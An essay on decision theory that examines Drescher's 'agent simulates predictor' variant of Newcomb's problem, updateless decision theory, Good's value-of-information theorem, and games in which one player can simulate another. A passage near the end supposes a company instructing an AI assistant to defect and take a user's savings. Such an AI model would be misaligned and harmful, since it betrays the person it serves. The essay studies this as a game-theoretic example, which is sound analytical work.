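# Declining to compute: should an agent avoid deducing what its predictor has done?

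## Newcomb's problem with an agent that can work out the prediction

Declining to compute means deliberately not deriving a fact that one could derive. For example, an agent with a fast computer might refuse to find out whether the millionth digit of pi is even. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it believes and wants. It seems odd because knowing more usually helps. Decision theorists came to it through a variant of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which someone has already predicted an agent's choice. In the variant, the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before it chooses, and it ends up with less money as a result.

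### The boxes and three ways of choosing

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes. A small transparent one always holds $1,000, and a large opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box (one-box) or take both (two-box). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the large box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows these rules and cares only about money.

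| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most discussions leave some of the problem's conditions unstated. Neal (2026) spells them out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes after the prediction, the agent has ample time to think, and the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look into the future. The agent must also know the whole set-up except the prediction itself, and nothing it knows or thinks of while deliberating should alter its estimate of the predictor's accuracy, whichever choice it considers. An agent that could calculate the prediction would violate the last two requirements. If it worked out that the predictor expects two-boxing, it would be certain that the predictor is right if it two-boxes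 and wrong if it one-boxes.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the theory as one in which the probabilities of outcomes depend causally, and not merely evidentially, on the option. The large box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and neither choice will change that. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column of the table, so the causal agent two-boxes without needing to estimate the predictor's accuracy. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that a friend who had seen inside the large box would advise taking both boxes, whatever it contained.

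Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the payoff the agent can expect given that it takes them. With a predictor that is right 95% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. The evidential agent therefore one-boxes, and with these payoffs it would do so for any accuracy above 50.05%. Schwarz sets an exercise in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the large box unless the agent pays $100,000. An evidential agent should pay. It can foresee that it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so looking is worth $51,000 in expectation, while paying the fee and one-boxing without looking is worth $850,000. A standard theory can therefore already recommend paying a large sum to stay ignorant of something the agent would otherwise observe.

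Wei Dai (2009) introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An updateless agent follows the policy, a complete plan of what to do on each possible observation, that was best by its beliefs before it observed anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the later version, UDT1.1. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), where U(E) is the utility of a possible history E and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to that history if it implements f. It picks the mapping f* with the highest total, and on receiving input X it returns f*(X). The agent also treats its choice as the output of an algorithm, so that everything else computing the same algorithm, or tracking its output, changes along with it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain this in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*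 with the case of two identical programs. An accurate forecast of the agent also tracks that output, so in Newcomb's problem the updateless agent reasons that if it one-boxes, the forecast will have been "one-box", and it takes only the large box.

UDT differs from evidential theory in how it treats observations, and the standard example is counterfactual mugging. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100 and someone tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. With an accurate predictor, the policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, compared with $100 for refusing. An agent that has seen the coin land heads and updated on it can only lose by paying, but the updateless agent still pays.

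### Logical uncertainty and known source code

An agent has to observe a coin toss to know how it landed, but mathematics or a program's code alone settles other facts, such as the millionth digit of pi or the output of a program whose code is available. These are logical facts, and logical uncertainty is a reasoner's uncertainty about them when it has not done the computation. Soares and Fallenstein describe a reasoner that has a program's source code and knows all the rules of logic, yet still cannot tell what the program will return. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives the example of mathematicians, who reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either that claim or its negation is likely a contradiction.

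Ordinary probability theory cannot represent such uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, a Bayesian agent that knew its own source code should therefore know its own action, which leaves it little to deliberate about. To handle this, Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the consequences of each choice, and left its workings as an open problem. The M in McAllister's formula stands for this subroutine.

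The agent and the predictor in this literature are usually programs, and each may have the other's source code. A program that has the other's code can run it to see what it outputs, or reason about what it does without running it, as a programmer can tell that a sorting routine will return a sorted list without sorting anything. If the agent and the predictor each tried to run the other in full, neither would finish, because the agent would be running a predictor that was running an agent, and so on without end.

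This is why a predictor that works by simulating the agent causes UDT no trouble. The agent would have to finish running its own program before it could finish running the predictor's, so it cannot know the prediction before it chooses. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a human being would have to work by simulation. A program whose design is known may be easier to predict, though, and reasoning about its type can be enough to predict what it does. The predictor in Drescher's problem works this way.

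### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, proposed the problem in April 2010. Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) published it on the forum LessWrong in May 2011, together with a formal version in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier Prisoner's Dilemma cases that show a similar difficulty, and described the new problem as a distillation of them. The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The predictor relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, and does not run the agent. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

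The agent runs the predictor's program and learns whether the forecast is "one-box" or "two-box". It then gives that forecast probability 1, and the probability stays at 1 whether the agent supposes that it one-boxes or that it two-boxes. This removes the link between choice and forecast that made one-boxing attractive in the ordinary problem. If the forecast was "two-box", the agent gets $0 by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing. If it was "one-box", the amounts are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases, so the agent two-boxes, as a causal agent would.

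The predictor can follow the argument in the last paragraph without simulating anything. It knows that the agent runs UDT and can work out the forecast, and it doesn't need to settle its own forecast first because the argument reaches the same conclusion for either one. It concludes that the agent will two-box and leaves the large box empty. The agent's simulation then accurately shows the predictor arriving at "two-box", and the agent takes both boxes and collects $1,000.

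A weaker agent facing the same problem might follow the same theory but be unable to run the predictor's program in the time it has, so it remains uncertain about the prediction. It knows that the predictor understands agents like itself, so it expects the prediction to match its choice, and it one-boxes. The predictor, which knows the agent's theory and its lack of computing power, expects this and fills the box. The weaker agent leaves with $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the stronger agent gets. Whether this difference should count against the stronger agent is disputed.

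The effect can also occur without boxes. Soares and Fallenstein borrow a game from Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. A human facing a UDT agent that can simulate humans writes 9, expecting the agent to predict this and write 1. Soares and Fallenstein call the result uncomfortable because the better predictor gets less.

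In Drescher's problem, the predictor correctly expects the agent to two-box. The case in which the agent one-boxes and finds the large box empty occurs only in the agent's deliberation, as an option it considers and rejects. Readers often misread the problem as involving a mistaken prediction, or a contradiction between the predictor foreseeing the choice and the agent reasoning as if the prediction would stay the same whatever it chose.

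To see which forecasts could come true, suppose the agent has run the predictor and knows its forecast. The agent could take one box or both in response to each of the two possible forecasts, which gives four possible patterns of response.

| If the forecast is "one-box" | If the forecast is "two-box" | Forecast that comes true | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-boxes | two-boxes | "two-box" | $1,000 |
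| one-boxes | one-boxes | "one-box" | $1,000,000 |
| one-boxes | two-boxes | either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| two-boxes | one-boxes | neither | depends on the forecast |

Drescher's agent has the pattern in the top row. It would two-box if it found that the box was full, which would make the forecast false, so no accurate predictor could have filled the box. An agent with the pattern in the next row also knows the forecast, but it would one-box whatever it found. Simulating the predictor therefore does it no harm, and it gets the million as long as the predictor can tell that it responds this way.

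In November 2010, in the discussion under cousin_it's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), a commenter named ata asked Slepnev why UDT would not one-box after finding out the forecast, given that it pays in counterfactual mugging after seeing the coin land heads. Slepnev answered that, in the implementations of UDT they then had, the agent would find no proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing. McAllister's formula helps explain how the two cases differ. The result of the coin toss is part of the input X, which has no influence on which policy the agent picks. But an agent that does not update on anything it sees can still update on everything it calculates. The forecast is not in X. The agent computes it while working out M, so the forecast already has probability 1 under every policy when the agent compares them.

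### Whether the agent has to simulate

In Drescher's set-up, the agent can simulate the predictor, but the predictor's reasoning relies on the stronger premise that the agent will do so. That premise does not follow from the set-up if the agent can leave this ability unused.

Wei Dai spelled out the stronger version in a comment under cousin_it's post, thirteen years after the original exchange. Dai wrote that UDT1.1 is not updateless about logical facts, and that the predictor can reason that an agent with enough computing power "will inevitably simulate me and then update on my prediction". Such an agent runs the predictor as part of evaluating its policies as thoroughly as its hardware allows, without weighing simulation against other actions. Advice not to simulate would therefore be of no use to it, and only a differently built agent could do better.

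Vladimir Nesov, replying to Dai, preferred a version in which the agent may simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and if it does, it need not use the result in any particular way. What the agent and predictor learn about each other then depends partly on how each behaves, and they may be able to foresee that too. In 2010 ata had already proposed that if an agent expects that working out the prediction will lead it to two-box and lose, it can choose not to work it out, decide in the usual way, and one-box. The predictor would correctly foresee that the agent would not simulate it to get the prediction, and would fill the box.

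In this version, an agent with any amount of computing power can get the million. But the agent must be able to tell, before it simulates, how simulating would affect its choice. The predictor's high-level understanding of the agent must also include its refusal to simulate; a predictor that saw only the fast hardware would leave the box empty. Slepnev's reply to ata did not dispute the reasoning about this case. Slepnev wrote that the challenge was to find a general theory that handles the case automatically, and that the formalisations of UDT that existed then "have no concept of 'stop thinking'".

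## Whether the agent's loss shows a fault in the agent

In November 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, included "agent simulates predictor" in a list of open problems in decision theory. He wrote that two-boxing was "obviously" not what the agent would want to do, and that a human could win the million in this problem while UDT could not. The stronger agent can do anything a human or a slower program can do, including leave some of its computing power unused. If it still ends up $999,000 poorer, the fault is probably in how it decides. Soares and Fallenstein take a similar view of the number-writing game, where the human's inability to predict UDT works like a first-mover advantage.

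Supporters of UDT have a particular reason to worry about the UDT agent's loss in Drescher's problem, because they use the same kind of comparison against causal decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein complain that causal decision theory recommends low-scoring actions in problems where high scores are possible. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. According to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, one-boxers must be doing something right, because they leave with a million dollars and two-boxers leave with a thousand.

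Declining to compute is meant as a remedy, so much depends on whether there is anything to cure.

### Riches and opportunities

Causal decision theorists deny that the poorer agent chose badly, even in the ordinary Newcomb problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, David Lewis (1981) answered the title's taunt on behalf of two-boxers: "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." He borrowed the moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who took the story to be about a good predictor who richly rewards irrationality. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer than people who fly economy, but not because they fly business class. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* draws the general distinction between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions.

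This defence suits Drescher's agent even better than it suits an ordinary two-boxer. The agent knows that the large box is empty, so it can have $1,000 or nothing, and it takes the $1,000. The weaker agent faced a full box and took $1,000,000 when it could have had $1,001,000. Judged only by what each could still affect, the stronger agent did as well as it could and the weaker one got $1,000 less than it could have.

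One can reply that the weaker agent's better opportunity wasn't luck, since the predictor filled the box because it expected the agent to one-box. An airline, by contrast, doesn't make people rich because it expects them to fly business class. Causal theorists can accept this and still say that, when the agent chooses, it can no longer affect the prediction. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue. Erica, who one-boxes, holds that long-run riches are evidence of rationality as long as the person repeatedly faces the same choice and makes it the same way. Chloe, who two-boxes, objects that Erica is still comparing people who had different opportunities.

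The money an agent loses probably can't settle on its own whether the agent is at fault. Bales (2018), in *Richness and Rationality*, defends Lewis and Terry Horgan's view that the argument from money leaves the debate over causal decision theory unresolved. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, observes that for almost any two theories, someone can find a case where one does better on average than the other. He describes a case where evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory.

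Wei Dai gives an example in which UDT agents do worse than a causal agent. Suppose a mutation turns one member of a population of UDT agents into a causal agent, and everyone knows that this has happened but not to whom. Two members drawn at random play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A UDT agent cooperates because its opponent is probably another UDT agent. The causal agent defects and does better than the rest. Dai calls this outcome weird but doesn't conclude that UDT is wrong. If he's right not to, then an agent's doing worse than another in some problem isn't enough to show that the theory it follows is wrong.

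But a defender of UDT cannot adopt Lewis's answer for Drescher's problem alone. If the UDT agent is excused because there was no million for it to choose, so is the causal agent in the ordinary problem, and the defender loses a large part of the argument for UDT.

Someone who accepts Lewis's answer has no reason to decline to compute once the predictor has acted. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it knows the forecast, so it gains nothing by refusing to work the forecast out. Before the predictor acts, the agent can gain by changing itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent about to face a problem in which causal theory does poorly would choose to modify itself first, since its new program could then influence what happens. But it would need to give itself a disposition to one-box. Refusing to compute helps only an agent that would one-box when ignorant of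 the forecast, and a causal agent would still take both boxes.

### Nesov's rock

Vladimir Nesov's objection in the 2010 thread does not rely on causal decision theory. Nesov wrote that the problem "basically says that the predictor is a rock", meaning that its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision. If the organisers replaced the predictor with a rock that had "two-box" painted on it, and left the large box empty because of those words, an agent that one-boxed would get nothing, and taking both boxes would plainly be right. On Nesov's account, the problem statement makes the predictor a two-boxing rock through an argument from outside the predictor's own decision process, and the agent loses because of that stipulation. Similarly, the human who demands $9 in the number-writing game is a "$9 rock", so it is unsurprising that a superintelligence settles for the remaining dollar.

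Nesov argued that the comparison with a human suffers from "explicit dependence bias". It gives each kind of agent a different problem. The human meets a predictor that expects one-boxing, and the UDT agent meets a predictor that expects two-boxing. The payoffs differ, but Nesov thought nothing followed from this, because each outcome is simply stipulated as part of its own problem. One could just as easily write a set of problems in which left-handed agents find full boxes, and nobody would learn from them how to choose. For Nesov, what matters is how things look to an agent that is already part of an environment and has to work out what to do there.

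Gary Drescher agreed that the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision in the sense of "dependency" that UDT then used. But he questioned whether that is the right sense to use when making decisions, since UDT's use of it is not a sufficient reason to think so. Nesov answered that the arguments behind UDT's notion of dependence might still be strong enough to cover this case, and that a dispute over UDT's answer doesn't disqualify those arguments. Slepnev sided with Drescher.

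Thirteen years later, Dai returned to the thread and rejected the comparison with a rock. The predictor forecasts two-boxing because it reasons that this agent will simulate it and update on the result. The same reasoning about a different kind of agent could lead to a different forecast.

The number-writing game is a good test of Dai's reply. The weaker player demands $9 only because it expects the stronger one to give way, whereas a 9 painted on a rock would stay the same whatever the stronger player did. If the stronger player were known to write 5 whatever its simulation showed, a demand for $9 would bring the total to $14 and leave both with nothing, so the weaker player would do best to write 5 as well.

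Dai's reply shows that the forecast depends on what kind of agent the predictor faces. It is less clear that the forecast depends on the agent's decision, which is the claim Nesov denied. The agent's action matches the forecast because the agent's program determines the action, and the predictor derives the forecast from facts about that program. But an agent that takes its program and the forecast as given will not find that one action leads to a better forecast than another, whereas someone choosing which of two programs to build will find that one leads to a better forecast. Nesov's account leaves room for this second comparison, since Nesov's example of a legitimate question is which AI to construct and submit one's decision to. Drescher's agent may therefore be choosing correctly for the agent it is, even though its designer would have done better to build a different one.

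In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests a way for the agent itself to make something like the designer's comparison. Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, tells an agent to suppose that a mathematical function returned something other than what it actually returns. Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain action in the present problem, which involves no mathematical impossibility. In Drescher's problem, this would restore the connection between the agent's choice and the forecast, because if the agent had been a one-boxer, the predictor would have been reasoning about a different program and could have reached a different forecast. But to make the comparison, the agent would have to set aside what it knows about its actual program and the actual forecast, and an agent that updates on everything it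 calculates does not do this.

In its strongest form, Nesov's objection removes the case for declining to compute. If the forecast is "two-box" whatever the agent does, an agent that declines to compute the forecast and one-boxes gets nothing, $1,000 less than if it had computed the forecast and two-boxed. But the objection loses its force in the version Nesov preferred when replying to Dai, where simulating the predictor is optional, because declining to compute can then affect the forecast.

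### Whether the problem is fair

Some critics accept that the agent's theory costs it the million but blame the problem, as they already do with the ordinary version. *Decision Theories*, a primer published on LessWrong, raises the worry that one can always devise problems that trick a rational agent while a dumber one chooses correctly by luck. An extreme case is a judge who punishes everyone except "alphabetical decision theorists", imaginary agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would give up a decision theory because it did badly there.

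The usual answer is that a fair problem rewards and punishes agents only for what they do, or for accurate predictions of what they do, regardless of how they came to do it. Newcomb's problem passes this test because the predictor treats all one-boxers alike, whether they act from evidential reasoning or superstition. The alphabetical judge fails it because two agents could make identical choices and receive different treatment. The test is imperfect, as functional decision theorists have noticed, because someone could keep a copy of one agent's program and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The original agent would always lose this game, even though only actions count in it.

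In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong asked whether Drescher's problem is fair and was inclined to think it is not. The predictor has limited computing power, so it can forecast an agent reliably only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. For example, two programs might both one-box whatever they learn, but one is three lines long and the other performs an enormous calculation first. The predictor can easily confirm what the short program does but may have to guess about the long one. If it guesses wrong, the long program finds an empty box even though it also one-boxes.

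Leong's point shows that the problem can be unfair to some agents, but Drescher's agent isn't one of them. The predictor understands it well enough to forecast correctly that it will take both boxes, and so leaves out the million. The agent isn't penalized for simulating the predictor either, since an agent that ran the same simulation and predictably one-boxed whatever the result would still get the million. Leong's kind of unfairness is more likely to affect an agent that tries to become a one-boxer, because it must also make the change clear to a predictor with less computing power than it has.

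The people who answered Leong disagreed about how to define a fair problem. One had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT, using single-player games, programs with access to a halting oracle (an imaginary device that reveals whether any program will stop) and formulas of provability logic. Drescher's problem fitted none of these classes and did not seem fair in spirit either. But this person had not found a satisfactory class for ordinary programs, and left the question open. Another thought the problem looked fair if the game is repeated many times, because a predictor that learns would come to track the agent's policy, whatever the agent's source code.

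Someone who claimed to have been the first to use the number-writing game against UDT gave a third answer, that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. That game captures something about bargaining, and Drescher's problem is a distillation of it. Leong replied that real problems can be unfair too, since in some games being more rational than a certain level gives the other players a reason to eliminate you.

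Leong seems right about this, but it does little to weaken the case for declining to compute. If the problem is unfair, the agent's loss is poor evidence against its theory, but the agent still loses the money. Leong did not dispute that the problem is worth considering, since people have to deal with an unfair world as best they can. An agent that expects to meet such predictors, and can get the million by not computing the forecast, has a reason not to compute it.

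Leong also suspected that any theory that does well on problems like this one must do badly on others. According to the third answer, a theory without this trade-off ought to exist, because one could combine a theory that handles these problems well with another that handles the rest. The combined theory would first identify the kind of problem it faces and then apply the appropriate theory. In Drescher's problem, though, if the theory for such cases works by not computing the forecast, the combined agent has to recognise its situation before it simulates the predictor.

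## How more computation can lower expected payoff

Drescher's agent ends up poorer because of something it can find out for free. This seems to conflict with a well-known result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice. I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reports that Frank Ramsey anticipated the argument in an unpublished note, as did Hosiasson in a 1931 paper. Good's reasoning is valid, so at least one of his premises must be false in Drescher's problem.

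### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either choose an act now, or first learn the answer to some question and then choose. Let Cr(E) be the probability it gives to answer E, and EU(A | E) the expected utility of act A once it has learned E. If it chooses now, it has to settle on a single act for every answer:

EU(choose now) = max over A of Σ Cr(E) · EU(A | E)

If it learns first, it can pick a different act for each answer:

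EU(learn first) = Σ Cr(E) · max over A of EU(A | E)

The agent's expected payoff is at least as high if it learns the answer before choosing. The act it would have chosen without the answer is still available, so it does at least as well under each answer, and therefore on average.

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes an investor choosing between a bond and a stock. The bond pays 1 for certain. The stock pays 3 with probability 2/3 and loses 4 with probability 1/3, an average of 2/3, so an uninformed investor buys the bond. An investor who first learns how the stock will do buys it when it will do well and otherwise buys the bond. This raises the average payoff to 7/3, so the information is worth 4/3.

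Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, call an observation "free" only if making it takes no money or time, means giving up no other opportunity, and does not affect any event on which the success of the acts depends, though it may change the agent's beliefs about those events. Their counterexamples to the theorem concern other premises. One involves a clock that an observer can read only roughly, and the other involves people who dislike risk in a way that expected utility theory forbids. Neither difficulty arises for Drescher's agent, since a completed simulation gives an exact answer and the agent cares only about its expected winnings.

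### The premise that fails

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case close to Drescher's, called Newcomb Revelation. Before choosing, the agent may look inside the large box, and the predictor has taken its response to this offer into account. Suppose the agent is convinced that it will decline to look and will one-box. It is then nearly certain that the box is full. An agent that looked would take both boxes whatever it saw, so Good's formula for learning first gives

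Cr(full) × $1,001,000 + Cr(empty) × $1,000,

which is close to $1,001,000. That is clearly wrong, because a predictor that expected the agent to look and then two-box would have left the box empty.

The formula goes wrong because it takes the probabilities of "full" and "empty" from an agent that does not look and applies them to one that does. For an evidential agent, the theorem requires each answer to be as probable given that the agent looks as it is given that the agent does any act A without looking: Cr(E | don't look, and do A) = Cr(E | look), for every act A. In Newcomb Revelation, an empty box is improbable given that the agent one-boxes without looking, but very probable given that it looks.

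Simulating the predictor breaks the same condition. The simulation doesn't change what the box contains, but a competent predictor would have expected an agent that simulates to two-box, so simulating is bad news about the contents. The theorem holds in this problem for a causal agent, which ignores such news when it ranks its options.

An agent following causal theory can also expect to do worse by learning more, as another case in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows. The agent must choose between a black box and a white one, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If the predictor expected the agent to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. If not, the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. The agent starts out 50% confident of each forecast. Without looking, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 in expectation. If it looks,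 it will become confident that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which by its earlier estimate is worth only 50 cents. So it prefers not to look, even though the weather doesn't affect what the boxes contain.

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's principle with a weaker one, that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can freely do so. They count doing the same thing under every answer as dependence. Under this principle, an agent in Drescher's problem would choose among the four patterns of response to the forecast, including the one that earns the million, which is to one-box whatever the forecast is. An agent that learns the forecast and then takes the best available act can't choose among patterns.

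### How much the ability costs

Let q be the probability that the predictor forecasts correctly, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing has an expected payoff of 1,000,000q dollars. Two-boxing always yields the $1,000, plus the million when the predictor is wrong, so its expected payoff is 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q) dollars. The two are equal when 2,000,000q = 1,001,000, which gives the evidential agent's threshold of 50.05%.

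An agent whose policy is to simulate the predictor and then make the best reply will always two-box. If the predictor foresees this with accuracy q, the agent gets the expected payoff of two-boxing.

| Accuracy q | One-box without simulating | Simulate, then make the best reply | Effect of simulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | +$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
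| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | −$799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | −$979,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | −$999,000 |

The 99% row matches the predictor in *Functional Decision Theory*. It is safer to read the $999,000 in the last row as the limit that the loss approaches as the predictor improves. With an infallible predictor, an agent that had computed the forecast "one-box" and then considered two-boxing would be conditioning on something impossible. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) keeps the predictor's error rate above zero in its formal version of Newcomb's problem, because the model must give every action a nonzero probability.

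These figures assume that the predictor is equally good at forecasting agents that simulate it and agents that don't. Suppose instead that it always fills the box for an agent that one-boxes in ignorance, but recognises a simulating agent with probability d. Simulating then yields an expected $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − d), which exceeds $1,000,000 only if d is below 0.001. The agent can gain at most $1,000 by outwitting the predictor, so even a small chance of being recognised makes simulating worse than one-boxing in ignorance.

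### Thinking as an expense

A more familiar reason not to compute something is that computing takes time and effort. Halpern and Pass imagine a person who must say whether a given number is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. Without a computer, many people would sensibly pass on all but the easiest numbers.

In their model, the decision maker chooses an algorithm M, and its expected utility is

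Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)).

Here s is the state of the world, t is the algorithm's input, O is its output and C is its complexity, for example its running time. To represent uncertainty about mathematics, Halpern and Pass allow "impossible" states in which a composite number counts as prime. The algorithm affects O and C but not Pr(s, t), the probability of s and t, so the model cannot represent the loss in Drescher's problem.

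If the forecast is part of the state and simulating costs a small amount, the agent's best choice under the model is not to simulate. But its best choice is then to take both boxes, since this pays $1,000 more than one-boxing when the probabilities are held fixed, so the agent avoids the cost of simulating but still doesn't get the million.

The loss in Drescher's problem differs from the expense of computing, and the difference is clearest in the value of a faster computer. Halpern and Pass define the value of a speedup as the increase in the best expected utility the agent can reach. If the agent never prefers to compute more for its own sake, this value can't be negative, because every algorithm does at least as well on the faster machine. But an agent that one-boxes only while it is too slow to simulate the predictor could lose $999,000 from a speedup, even if time and electricity were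 free.

In Halpern and Pass's framework too, reducing the penalty for computation can lower payoffs when there are two players. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) considers a Prisoner's Dilemma played for a known number of rounds. In each round, both players score 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player −5. When computation carries no penalty, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone) is for both to defect throughout. Both should defect in the last round, hence also in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

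Now suppose that points are deducted from a player's payoff for using memory. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, which requires no memory because each player receives that move as a signal. The best reply is to cooperate until the final round and then defect, which gains 2 points but requires keeping count of the rounds. If players discount each later round by a factor δ, the gain is worth 2δ^N in a game of N rounds. Halpern and Pass prove that both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium when the deduction for using memory is at least this large, δ is between 0.5 and 1, and N is greater than 2. With δ = 0.9 and 20 rounds, a deduction of a quarter of a point is enough.

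Neither player incurs this penalty for using memory in equilibrium, but it helps both by removing a temptation that each would otherwise expect the other to give in to. Extra computing power can still benefit the player who has it. If only one player is exempt from the penalty, there is an equilibrium in which that player cooperates until the last round and then defects against an opponent who still plays tit for tat. The exempt player gains 2 points in that round, because the penalty would outweigh the opponent's gain from a better reply.

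### Games in which one player can simulate the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies the strategic effect of simulation. It takes an ordinary two-player game and gives one player the option to give up c units of payoff, learn exactly what the other player will do, and make the best reply. The simulated player either doesn't know whether the other has used this option or can't react to it.

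In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If she trusts it but Bobble has instructed it to defect, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks out, neither gains or loses anything. Without simulation, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium, and Alice walks out.

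Suppose Alice can simulate the assistant for $7,000. A new equilibrium appears in which Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Neither gains by deviating. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and an average of 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 by defecting. Alice gets an average of 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 by trusting blindly and 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 by simulating. Both are better off than when she walks out, but the old equilibrium still exists, so simulation doesn't guarantee the better outcome.

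Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the original game, except in some games with tied payoffs.

The result depends on what the simulator learns. A follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), studies a simulator that learns only the probabilities of the other player's actions. In its trust game, cooperation earns each side $20,000, theft moves $100,000 from Alice to Bob, and simulating costs $2,000. Once Alice has paid to simulate Bob's robot, she will trust it if it cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, about 83%. Bob has no reason to make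 it cooperate more often, so she can never recover the cost of simulating, and she walks out. Simulation becomes useful again if she can also trust the robot partially, because Bob must then keep the rate at about 88% to stop her from choosing that safer option. The 2023 model fits Drescher's problem better, since Drescher's agent learns the actual forecast.

Simulation can also make both players worse off. In another of the 2023 examples, one player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100, and the other would protect their share with a four-letter password. Guessing the password would raise the first player's payoff to 200, but a wrong guess leads to jail. Without simulation, the first player doesn't risk guessing, and the business goes ahead. If the first player can cheaply simulate the choice of password, the second expects a theft and refuses to take part. Each player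 then loses the 100 they would have earned, and the first has no chance to profit from simulating because there is no business to rob.

The game closest to Drescher's problem hurts only the simulator. The simulator chooses a row and the other player a column, and each cell lists the simulator's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses Down. The row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If the row player has the option to simulate for free, the column player can choose Right, expecting the row player to discover this and reply with Up. The row player then gets 1, half as much as before, and the column player gets 2. The original equilibrium still exists, but it no longer withstands small mistakes by the players, and it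 disappears if someone pays the row player to simulate.

### Newcomb's problem as a simulation game

The number-writing game works the same way. The human writes 9 because the other player will foresee it and settle for 1. In both games, the player who can be simulated gains the advantage of moving first. Likewise, in Nesov's preferred version of Drescher's problem, the option not to simulate protects the agent only if the predictor expects the agent to use it.

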